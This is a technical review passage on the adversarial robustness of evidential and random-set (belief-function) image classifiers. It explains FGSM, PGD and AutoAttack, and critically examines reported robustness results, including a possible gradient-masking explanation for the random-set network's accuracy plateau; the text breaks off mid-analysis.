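# Adversarial robustness of evidential and belief-function classifiers compared with standard deep networks

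## Adversarial attacks and classifiers that can report ignorance

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, and most of these output a probability for each label. Such a network can correctly label well over 90% of ordinary test images but mislabel almost all of them after someone alters their pixels by amounts too small to notice. The altered images are called adversarial examples, and a network's adversarial robustness is how well it withstands them.

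Some researchers have replaced the probability vector with an output that also shows how much evidence the network has. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) trains networks to output an amount of evidence for each class. *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) trains them to output degrees of belief in sets of classes. Both groups wanted a classifier that could signal ignorance, and both reported that their networks withstood adversarial attacks better than the alternatives they tried. It isn't obvious why the ability to signal ignorance should make a network more robust. Judging the claim requires some background from both fields, starting with adversarial attacks.

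### What an attacker may do

If a network correctly assigns a picture x to class c, an adversarial example for x is any valid picture within distance ε of x that the network assigns to another class. The definition depends on the choice of ε, called the perturbation budget, and on how distance between pictures is measured. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a valid picture is one whose values all stay in that range. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives this definition and calls the set of valid pictures within distance ε of x the threat model.

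The most common distance is the max norm, ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any pixel value. A budget of 8/255 in this norm lets the attacker change every value in the picture at once by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, is the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per picture. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 often used for these pictures.

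The pixel scale matters just as much. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked MNIST's handwritten digits with a max-norm budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 64 grey levels. They justified this budget by arguing that the digits are nearly pure black and white and that people can still read them. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.1, but the images had been preprocessed so that their values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so this 0.1 is not a tenth of the way from black to white.

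Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that such small changes work because deep networks are close to linear, a property designers favor because it makes the networks easy to train. Suppose one unit of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with an average weight size of m. An attacker who shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, this effect grows with the number of inputs. On a CIFAR-10 picture, an ε of 8/255 moves the sum by about 96 times the average weight size.

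### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Training a network means changing its weights θ so as to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network does badly on picture x with true label y. An attacker with access to the network can run the same machinery the other way, holding the weights still and changing the picture so as to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

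x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel value, and how steeply. FGSM uses only the direction and moves every value by the full ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This high confidence in wrong answers is a large part of why uncertainty researchers took an interest in adversarial examples.

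Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection. Whenever a step leaves the permitted set, the attack moves to the nearest image inside it. For the max norm, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. The attacker may start at a random point within the budget and repeat the attack from other points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

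Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It can only overstate the network's true robustness, because another attack within the same budget might succeed where this one failed. Croce and Hein traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to its usual loss, cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic when the network gives the true class a probability very near 1. A network can therefore look robust merely because its gradients are useless to the attacker, a condition known as gradient masking.

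AutoAttack is a set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε, check progress at intervals, and if it has stalled, halve the step and return to the best point so far. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of differences between the network's raw scores, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 changes per picture and checks how each one affects the output scores.

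Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had proposed robust models. For all but two, robust accuracy was lower than published, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10%. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible one. An adaptive attack, designed for the defence under test, may find examples that a fixed set of attacks misses.

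### Adversarial training as a yardstick

The defence that has best survived these tests is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, a search for the perturbation δ that increases the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network on a batch of training pictures, then updates the weights on the attacked versions, so the attacks adapt as the network changes. This takes much more compute than ordinary training because every step includes a whole attack.

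Adversarial training works, up to a point. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest PGD attack, whereas ordinarily trained networks keep almost none. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the 98 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 8/255. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of clean pictures correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack; the average over all 98 is 53.44% under attack. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean pictures, by an average of 7.9 points across the 41 models for which Bunzel could find the accuracy of exactly the same architecture trained without it.

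These figures provide a scale for judging the claims about belief-function and evidential networks. If changing only a network's output layer and loss could produce high robust accuracy at this perturbation budget, it would rival the results of years of work on adversarial training, a computationally intensive method, without showing the network any attacked images. That is possible in principle, but the claim needs tests at least as strong as those applied to adversarially trained networks.

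Adversarial training does not automatically correct misplaced confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their maxout network on FGSM examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the ones it still misclassified was 81.4%.

### What a single probability vector leaves out

A standard network computes a raw score zₖ for each class and passes the scores through the softmax function, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The results are positive and sum to one, so they can be treated as probabilities. But if every score rises by the same amount, the increase cancels and the results stay the same. Two classes each get 0.5 whether their scores are both 1 or both 9. The softmax output therefore omits any information the overall level of the scores might have carried about the strength of support for any class.

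The loss matters because an even split can arise in two different situations. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate them by asking whether a fair coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases. A dictionary settles the question about the word, but no ordinary information settles the one about the coin. Aleatoric uncertainty, as with the coin, comes from randomness in the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty, as with the word, comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it.

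Averaging over many candidate models does not preserve the distinction between irreducible chance and missing information if only the average is kept. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, a person who knows that a coin is fair and a person who considers every possible bias equally likely both give heads a probability of one half. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also caution that the boundary between chance and missing information depends on the setting. Two classes may overlap when a classifier uses one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it uses two, so part of what looked like irreducible chance was missing information.

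The type of uncertainty may not matter if a system must always answer. It matters in selective classification, where the system may decline and pass the case to a person. An equal split of probability between classes is an ambiguous warning, and softmax networks often fail to give even that. Sensoy and colleagues tested LeNet, an early convolutional network, on an image of the digit 1 rotated in steps. LeNet labelled it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with quite high probabilities for these wrong answers.

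### Belief functions

A belief function avoids the problem by assigning support to a set of classes without dividing it among the members. Manchingal and colleagues introduce the idea with a die whose 1 and 2 faces are covered. When either face comes up, the observer learns only that the result was "1 or 2". The probability of one third is assigned to the pair, because the observer has no basis for dividing it between the two faces.

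In general, one assigns to each set A of classes a mass m(A) that is zero or positive, with all masses summing to one. The belief in a set is the total mass on the set itself and on every smaller set inside it:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all B contained in A

Manchingal and colleagues work through a case with three classes, where {c₁} has mass 0.5, {c₃} has mass 0.1 and the pair {c₁, c₂} has mass 0.4. The belief in {c₁, c₂} is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, because both masses support the claim that the answer is c₁ or c₂. The belief in {c₂, c₃} is only 0.1. The 0.4 on {c₁, c₂} does not count towards it, since the answer might be c₁. One can also recover masses from beliefs. The mass on {c₁, c₂} is Bel({c₁, c₂}) − Bel({c₁}) − Bel({c₂}) = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.4.

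A classifier eventually has to name a class. For that purpose Smets and Kennes (1994), in *The transferable belief model*, distinguish a level at which one holds beliefs, expressed as a belief function, from a level at which one makes decisions, expressed as ordinary probabilities. The bridge between the two is the pignistic probability (from the Latin for a wager), which splits the mass of each set equally among its members:

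BetP(c) = Σ m(A) / |A|, over all A that contain c

Here |A| is the number of classes in A. In the example, c₁ gets 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.7, c₂ gets 0.4/2 = 0.2 and c₃ gets 0.1, so the classifier would output c₁.

One can instead leave the mass unsplit and consider every probability vector consistent with the beliefs, meaning that it gives each set at least as much probability as the belief in that set. These vectors form the credal set. Within it, the probability of c₁ ranges from the belief in c₁, 0.5, to one minus the belief in the set of all other classes, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Manchingal and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the width of this interval for the most likely class, which here is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

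| Class | Mass on the class alone | Pignistic probability | Range in the credal set | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
| c₂ | 0 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| c₃ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 exactly | 0 |

The coin now has mass 0.5 on {heads} and 0.5 on {tails}, while the Swahili word has mass 1 on the pair {head, tail}. The pignistic probabilities are all one half, but the interval has width 0 for the coin and width 1 for the word. Smets, in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, warns that the label "Dempster–Shafer theory" covers several incompatible interpretations of this mathematics, including one that treats beliefs as lower bounds on probabilities. The width measure depends on that interpretation.

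### Dirichlet evidence

Sensoy and colleagues' evidential networks achieve a similar result by a different method. They replace the softmax with a layer that outputs the evidence for each of K classes as a number eₖ ≥ 0, and they learn these numbers through a loss function designed for the purpose. Adding one to each number gives the parameters αₖ = eₖ + 1 of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability vectors. The sum of the parameters, S, is the distribution's strength. When S is large, the distribution concentrates around one vector. When there is no evidence, every parameter is 1 and all probability vectors are equally likely.

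From the same numbers come a belief for each class, an uncertainty mass and a predicted probability:

bₖ = eₖ / S, u = K / S, p̂ₖ = αₖ / S

Suppose there are ten classes and the network outputs evidence of 40 for one class and none for the others. Then S = 40 + 10 = 50. The belief in the favoured class is 40/50 = 0.8 and the uncertainty mass is 10/50 = 0.2. The predicted probability is 41/50 = 0.82 for the favoured class and 1/50 = 0.02 for each of the rest.

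This is a belief function that assigns mass only to single classes and to the set of all classes. It assigns 0.8 to the favoured class and the remaining 0.2 to the whole set, meaning "any of the ten". Splitting that 0.2 equally adds 0.02 to each class and brings the favoured class to 0.82, so the mean of the Dirichlet distribution is the same as the pignistic probability. The credal interval runs from 0.8 to 1 for the favoured class and from 0 to 0.2 for every other class, so all ten intervals have width u.

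The Dirichlet form distinguishes a tie from ignorance. Evidence of 1,000 for each of ten classes gives every class a probability of 0.1 with u at about 0.001, whereas no evidence gives the same probabilities with u = 1. But ten classes have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and the Dirichlet form puts mass on at most 11 of them. It cannot represent the three-class example, where c₃ had a probability of exactly 0.1 and all the ignorance lay between c₁ and c₂.

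An evidential network computes its evidence from the pixels using a trained function, just as a standard network computes a softmax score. An evidence of 40 therefore does not mean that the network has seen forty relevant training pictures. Anyone who can compute gradients of the network's loss can also compute gradients of its evidence.

### Three things "robust" can mean

Researchers have hoped that uncertainty estimates would help against adversarial attacks because adversarial examples are not natural images, so a network that recognises unfamiliar inputs should report high uncertainty on them. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues attacked several kinds of Dirichlet network and asked whether a classifier should flag an attacked image or still classify it correctly. They preferred correct classification, because a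 perturbation that means nothing to a person should not change a classifier's answer. Reports in this field have used "robustness" to mean either of these properties, and also a third that concerns only the uncertainty score.

**Label robustness** means that the predicted class stays correct under attack. It is measured by robust accuracy, the figure reported on adversarial training leaderboards. An evidential or belief-function classifier normally chooses the label from the pignistic probabilities, regardless of the width of the credal set. In the Dirichlet form, the uncertainty mass adds the same amount to every class, so it cannot change which class has the highest probability. Reporting ignorance therefore cannot directly improve label robustness, and any gain must come from how training with the evidential or belief-function output changes the rest of the network.

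**Error flagging** means that when an attack changes the label, the classifier reports high uncertainty about its wrong answer. A network with zero robust accuracy could still be safe to use in this sense if it declines to answer on the pictures it gets wrong. Error flagging is measured by how well the uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones, or attacked pictures from clean ones. The test must include clean pictures because a classifier that reports total ignorance about every picture would flag every attack but be useless.

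**Score robustness** means that an attacker cannot push the uncertainty score up or down. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) treats attacks on the score as a separate threat. The attacker looks for a perturbation within the budget that minimises the score (an overconfidence attack) or maximises it (an underconfidence attack), whether or not the label is correct. If software outlines tumours, an underconfidence attack would make doctors recheck correct outlines, and an overconfidence attack would let wrong ones through unchecked.

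An attack can corrupt a classifier's uncertainty scores without changing its labels. The attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) moves correctly classified images towards the boundary between classes without crossing it, which makes them look uncertain, and moves misclassified images further from the boundary, which makes them look certain. A user who monitors only accuracy won't notice. Because no image has to cross a boundary, the attack does damage with perturbations too small for an ordinary label attack to achieve much.

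## Random-set neural networks: how they work and the robustness they report

A random-set neural network (RS-NN) outputs a belief value for each set of classes in a chosen list. Manchingal and colleagues presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 and described its robustness to adversarial attacks as "remarkable", though they used the more modest phrase "increased robustness" in their conference slides. On CIFAR-10, an attack that cut a standard network's accuracy to zero left RS-NN at about 60%, even though RS-NN had not been trained on attacked images.

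RS-NN wraps an existing network, keeping the layers that turn an image into a list of features and changing only the output layers and the loss. Training on CIFAR-10 took 113 minutes, compared with 85 for the standard network.

### Choosing the sets

An RS-NN could in principle have an output for every subset of the classes. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, counting the empty one, but a hundred have about 10³⁰, which is too many. Manchingal and colleagues therefore select K sets of two or more classes and add them to the single classes. They used 20 such sets for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, 200 for a dataset with 100 classes and 3,000 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. An RS-NN for CIFAR-10 thus has 30 outputs, 10 for the single classes and 20 for the selected sets.

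The selection looks for classes whose pictures resemble each other in the eyes of an ordinary classifier:

1. Train a standard ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, and record the features that its second-to-last layer computes for each training picture.
2. Compress these features to three numbers with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. Every picture is now a point in three-dimensional space.
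3. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the points of each class and draw the ellipsoid that should contain 95% of them.
4. Score each set of classes by the volume that all its ellipsoids share, divided by the total volume they cover. Keep the K sets with the highest scores.

The algorithm scores pairs first, then sets of three, and so on, stopping once a larger size no longer changes the list. Stopping early doesn't miss any high-scoring sets, because adding a class to a set can only shrink the shared volume and enlarge the total, so if no set of three scores high enough, no set of four can.

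In the CIFAR-10 outputs that Manchingal and colleagues print, some of the chosen sets make obvious sense, such as {deer, cat} and {horse, dog}, but others don't, such as {cat, truck} and {ship, bird}. The compression to three dimensions may explain the odd pairs, since it cannot preserve all the distances between pictures.

The RS-NN with 30 outputs classified 93.53% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 92.66% for the version with an output for every subset. According to the group, the many irrelevant sets make it harder for the network to learn.

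### Targets and loss

During training, a standard network has a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. RS-NN has a target for each set A in its list:

Bel(A) = 1 if the true class is in A, and 0 otherwise

For a picture of the digit 3, the target is 1 for every listed set that includes 3, such as {3}, {0, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. These are the values of a belief function with all its mass on the true class. Its credal set has width zero, so every training target expresses complete certainty. Any ignorance in the outputs for a new picture must therefore come from how the trained network generalises.

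The output layer passes each raw score z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which gives a number between 0 and 1. Softmax makes the outputs compete, because they must sum to one. The sigmoid handles each output separately. In effect the network answers a yes-or-no question for every set, namely whether the true class is in it, and the main part of the loss is the average binary cross-entropy of the answers:

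L_BCE = − average over A of [ Bel(A) · log b(A) + (1 − Bel(A)) · log(1 − b(A)) ]

Here b(A) is the network's output for the set A. The loss approaches zero when every output is correct and nearly certain.

Separate answers can contradict each other. Nothing in the sigmoid prevents an output of 0.9 for {cat} and 0.2 for {cat, dog}, although the belief in a set can never be lower than the belief in one of its parts. Manchingal and colleagues therefore add two penalties:

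L = L_BCE + α · M_r + β · M_s

The penalties M_r and M_s grow when the masses implied by the outputs are negative or do not sum to one. The group set both penalty weights, α and β, to 0.001 after finding that heavier penalties reduce accuracy. These light penalties encourage valid belief functions but do not guarantee them. An alternative loss that forces the masses to be valid gave slightly lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 (92.47%).

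### From beliefs to a label and an uncertainty score

At test time RS-NN converts the beliefs into masses with a formula known as Möbius inversion:

m(A) = Σ (−1)^|A∖B| · Bel(B), over all B contained in A

The exponent is the number of classes in A but not in B. For a pair of classes, the formula reduces to the subtraction in the earlier three-class example. The method then sets any negative mass to zero and gives the set of all classes the mass needed to bring the total to one.

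One printed example, a rotated handwritten 1, shows how much this correction can change the outputs. The standard network labelled it a 2 with a probability that rounds to 1. RS-NN had a belief of 0.999 in {1, 2} and 0.924 in {1}, which in a valid belief function would leave at most 0.075 for {2}. But the corrected masses are 0.556 on {1}, 0.423 on {2} and 0.020 on {1, 9}, so the raw outputs did not form a valid belief function. The correction also seems to have scaled the masses down, since belief and mass should be equal for a single class, but {1} has a belief of 0.924 and a mass of 0.556.

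The corrected masses give class 1 a pignistic probability of 0.556 plus half of 0.020, or 0.566, and class 2 a probability of 0.423, so RS-NN predicted the correct label.

Besides the credal width, Manchingal and colleagues compute a second uncertainty score, the entropy of the pignistic probabilities:

H = − Σ BetP(c) · log BetP(c), over all classes c

With base-2 logarithms, the entropy runs from 0 for complete certainty to 3.32 bits for an even split among ten classes. The two scores can indicate different levels of uncertainty. For the rotated 1, the entropy is about 1.1 bits, but the credal width is only about 0.02, because nearly all the mass is on single classes. An ordinary probability vector could express this uncertainty between 1 and 2 equally well.

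The sets matter more in another example, a rotated 8 that the standard network labelled as a 6 with 99.95% confidence. RS-NN assigned a mass of 0.208 to {6, 8}, 0.200 to {1, 8, 9} and 0.196 to {8}. It predicted 8 with a probability of 0.498, an entropy of 2.16 bits and a credal width of 0.58.

Such uncertainty is rare on ordinary pictures. The average credal width was 0.007 on the CIFAR-10 test set. On two kinds of pictures that RS-NN had not seen in training, it was 0.260 for photographs of house numbers and 0.587 for photographs of landscapes and buildings. RS-NN gives wider intervals for unfamiliar pictures, but this alone does not show that the width measures lack of knowledge.

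### How the group tested robustness

Manchingal and colleagues compared RS-NN with three other networks, all built on ResNet50:

- a standard convolutional network (CNN) with softmax outputs;
- a Laplace-bridge Bayesian neural network (LB-BNN), which treats network weights as uncertain and uses an approximation to turn that uncertainty into a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities;
- an epistemic neural network (ENN), which they group with ensembles, methods that estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several models.

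They attacked each network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with FGSM and PGD, at budgets from 0.005 to 0.05. PGD took ten steps of 1/255. The attacks were designed to raise cross-entropy for the CNN and the full RS-NN loss for RS-NN. They then counted how many images kept their correct label, taking RS-NN's label from the pignistic probabilities. This measures the robustness of the labels but not of the uncertainty scores.

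The step size suggests that pixel values ran from 0 to 1. If so, the budgets run from just over one grey level to about 13, and 0.03 is close to the 8/255 used in CIFAR-10 robustness leaderboards. The comparison is still loose, because the group enlarged every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives an attacker 49 times as many values to change in a CIFAR-10 picture. This would make the test harder for every network and may help explain why the CNN failed at such small budgets.

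The two largest PGD budgets, 0.04 and 0.05, are effectively the same test. In the group's formula, the attack starts from the original image, so ten steps of 1/255 can change a pixel value by at most 0.039, which is below both limits. On CIFAR-10, each of the four networks has the same accuracy at both budgets.

An earlier version of the paper tests only the CNN and RS-NN, using FGSM on MNIST. Its leftover mention of an "anonymous PDF linked to this response" suggests that Manchingal and colleagues first ran the test for peer reviewers. The published paper adds CIFAR-10, PGD and the other two networks. Both versions give the same accuracies for the CNN and RS-NN under FGSM on MNIST, but the clean accuracies rose slightly, from 98.90% to 99.12% for the CNN and from 99.17% to 99.71% for RS-NN.

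### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures that each network classified correctly, by attack and budget.

| Attack | Network | No attack | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | CNN | 92.08 | 41.54 | 20.88 | 9.18 | 5.81 | 4.05 |
| FGSM | RS-NN | 93.53 | 63.42 | 61.73 | 61.67 | 61.53 | 60.35 |
| FGSM | LB-BNN | 89.95 | 23.95 | 10.54 | 6.17 | 5.96 | 6.47 |
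| FGSM | ENN | 91.55 | 62.29 | 42.64 | 24.12 | 16.39 | 11.20 |
| PGD | CNN | 92.08 | 23.82 | 2.47 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD | RS-NN | 93.53 | 60.23 | 59.98 | 59.97 | 59.97 | 59.97 |
| PGD | LB-BNN | 89.95 | 6.28 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PGD | ENN | 91.55 | 33.95 | 4.40 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0 |

PGD reduced the accuracy of three of the networks to almost zero by a budget of 0.02, as usually happens without adversarial training. RS-NN lost correct predictions on a third of the test set at the smallest budget, but its accuracy under PGD fell by only 0.26 points between budgets of 0.005 and 0.05.

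RS-NN's 59.97% is higher than the 53.44% average that Bunzel found for the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under AutoAttack. But RS-NN was tested with ten steps of PGD, a much weaker attack, so we can't tell from these figures whether it is more robust than the leaderboard's networks.

The curve also has an odd shape. About 60% of the test pictures seem immune to any budget in the range, while most of the rest fail at little more than one grey level. A larger budget would normally let the attacker succeed on more pictures. Manchingal and colleagues attribute the plateau to zero gradients on pictures that RS-NN classifies correctly and with high confidence.

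The other networks' results also suggest that modelling uncertainty does not by itself make a network robust. LB-BNN represents uncertainty explicitly, yet under PGD at 0.005 its accuracy was 6.28%, compared with 23.82% for the plain CNN. ENN did better than the CNN at small perturbation budgets, and under FGSM at 0.005 its accuracy was within about one percentage point of RS-NN's, but under PGD it fell almost as quickly as the CNN's. If RS-NN's advantage is real, it must come from something more specific than having an uncertainty estimate.

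### Results on MNIST

On handwritten digits, the best network depends on the budget.

| Attack | Network | No attack | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | CNN | 99.12 | 98.25 | 94.82 | 72.62 | 49.75 | 32.43 |
| FGSM | RS-NN | 99.71 | 98.46 | 95.84 | 91.90 | 90.62 | 89.72 |
| FGSM | LB-BNN | 99.58 | 99.07 | 98.64 | 97.15 | 80.51 | 34.25 |
| FGSM | ENN | 99.07 | 98.56 | 92.98 | 51.51 | 35.04 | 9.47 |
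| PGD | CNN | 99.12 | 98.90 | 55.44 | 14.03 | 8.11 | 6.58 |
| PGD | RS-NN | 99.71 | 99.13 | 93.39 | 91.06 | 89.25 | 89.02 |
| PGD | LB-BNN | 99.58 | 99.35 | 99.01 | 33.67 | 16.35 | 13.64 |
| PGD | ENN | 99.07 | 98.43 | 78.09 | 20.64 | 9.94 | 0.93 |

LB-BNN led under FGSM up to a budget of 0.02 and under PGD up to 0.01. At a PGD budget of 0.01, it classified 99.01% of the digits correctly, compared with 93.39% for RS-NN. LB-BNN's accuracy then fell by about 65 points as the PGD budget rose to 0.02. RS-NN's accuracy levelled off at around 89%. It also levelled off on CIFAR-10, but at a lower level.

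These budgets are small for MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, five times the largest value here. The group therefore did not test RS-NN over most of the range in which the digits remain legible.

At the smallest budget, 0.005, the CNN, RS-NN and LB-BNN all have higher accuracy under PGD than under FGSM (98.90% against 98.25% for the CNN). Both attacks had the same budget, so the ten-step PGD must have missed some adversarial examples that the one-step FGSM found. The differences are under one percentage point, but they suggest that the group did not tune PGD for small budgets, where a single step of 1/255 covers nearly 80% of the budget. Repeating PGD from several random starting points, or keeping the more damaging result of the two attacks for each picture, would have given tighter estimates of robustness.

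### Confidence in wrong answers

Manchingal and colleagues built RS-NN mainly to signal ignorance, so flagging errors matters at least as much here as keeping the correct label under attack. Their evidence on flagging is two images of a handwritten 3, altered by FGSM attacks with budgets of 0.01 and 0.05. The CNN classified both as a 4. On the image where the CNN was 99.01% confident, RS-NN predicted {6} at 32.59%, which is also wrong but would fall below any sensible threshold for acting on a prediction. On the image where the CNN was 96.74% confident, RS-NN predicted {3, 6} at 48.25%.

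The second answer contains the true class, and only a set-valued classifier can give this sort of output. Its score isn't directly comparable with the CNN's, because the CNN's softmax confidence of 96.74% is the probability of one class, whereas the 48.25% applies to a pair of classes. A user who needs a single label would have to use the pignistic probabilities, which the example does not include.

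The examples show that RS-NN can give a wrong or vague answer with high uncertainty where a CNN gives a wrong answer with high confidence, but they can't show how often this happens. The group plotted confidence scores for CIFAR-10 images with random noise and rotation, and found lower confidence on the ones RS-NN misclassified. They did not plot these scores for attacked images.

### Random noise and rotation

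Manchingal and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits. The first column below gives the standard deviation of the noise, and the other columns give the percentage of digits classified correctly.

| Noise | CNN | RS-NN | LB-BNN | ENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93.40 | 96.90 | 98.47 | 97.81 |
| 0.3 | 79.08 | 85.36 | 95.26 | 90.76 |
| 0.4 | 79.15 | 85.91 | 80.18 | 75.41 |
| 0.5 | 58.33 | 68.33 | 61.56 | 58.99 |
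| 0.6 | 40.19 | 51.46 | 43.28 | 45.70 |
| 0.7 | 28.15 | 37.18 | 31.41 | 36.97 |
| 0.8 | 28.59 | 38.05 | 24.55 | 31.51 |

LB-BNN again leads at low noise, by almost ten points over RS-NN at 0.3, and ENN also beats RS-NN at the two lowest levels. RS-NN leads from 0.4 upwards, though by only 0.21 points over ENN at 0.7. RS-NN correctly classified 47.71% of digits rotated by random angles over the full circle, compared with 45.86% for the CNN.

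RS-NN also beats the CNN at every level of random noise, but never by more than 12 points, and its accuracy declines roughly in step with the CNN's. Against PGD on the same digits, the gap is 81 points at a budget of 0.03, and RS-NN's accuracy hardly declines. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because random noise isn't aimed at a network's weak points and these amounts of noise are far larger than the attack budgets. Even so, it is suspicious that RS-NN performs exceptionally well only when the perturbation comes from its own gradients.

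### Attacks and comparisons missing from the tests

Both attacks that Manchingal and colleagues used follow the gradient of the loss, so neither works on an image where that gradient is zero. The group did not run AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had recommended as a minimum test in 2020, or any attack that works without gradients. Nor did they design an adaptive attack for RS-NN, such as one aimed at the pignistic probabilities, which decide the label, rather than at the training loss. They may have chosen lighter tests because they did not propose RS-NN mainly as a defence, but a claim of remarkable robustness needs stronger ones.

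The choice of comparison networks also limits the claim. The experiments include no adversarially trained network, so they compare RS-NN only with networks that would not be expected to withstand PGD. They also leave out Dirichlet evidential networks, which are the closest relatives of RS-NN and the subject of similar robustness claims. (LB-BNN produces a Dirichlet distribution, but from a Bayesian approximation rather than by learning evidence directly.) *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops RS-NN further, includes an evidential network in comparisons of uncertainty on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

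Attacking RS-NN with K = 0 would help identify the cause of the plateau. In that setting, RS-NN has no sets of several classes and becomes an ordinary classifier with ten sigmoid outputs and a binary cross-entropy loss. Manchingal and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a Vision Transformer, a different type of network, and found somewhat lower clean accuracy than with a small number of sets, but they did not attack that version. If it showed the same plateau, the belief function could not be what protects RS-NN, and the sigmoid and the loss would be the next candidates to examine.

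RS-NN mislabeled about 40% of CIFAR-10 pictures under PGD at every budget from 0.005 up, and uncertainty scores for two handwritten digits are too few to tell whether such scores would have warned a user about these errors. The missing measurement is simpler to obtain for error flagging, because the group already computed credal widths and entropies for thousands of clean and unfamiliar pictures, and the same code could have produced them for the attacked test sets.

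## Why the random-set network's accuracy stops falling under attack

Manchingal and colleagues suggest that the gradient is zero on the pictures that RS-NN classifies correctly and confidently. If so, FGSM and PGD return those pictures unchanged, whatever the perturbation budget, and RS-NN classifies them correctly again. That would explain why accuracy stops falling, but it is also a reason to doubt the result, because testing RS-NN on unchanged pictures only repeats the test on clean ones.

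### How a zero gradient stops the attack

Take one of RS-NN's sigmoid outputs, with raw score z, belief b and target t (1 or 0). For the cross-entropy part of the loss, the slope with respect to the raw score is

∂L_BCE/∂z = (b − t) / 30

The 30 appears because the loss is an average over RS-NN's 30 outputs for CIFAR-10. To get the gradient for a pixel value, the attacker's software multiplies each output's slope by the rate at which that output's raw score changes with the pixel value, then adds the 30 products. If b equals t for every output, every slope is zero, so the gradient is zero for every pixel.

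In exact arithmetic b never equals t, because the sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, however, the sigmoid of a raw score above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, so an output with a target of 1 contributes nothing. An output with a target of 0 contributes nothing only when its raw score is below about −87, because 32-bit numbers can be as small as about 10⁻³⁸.

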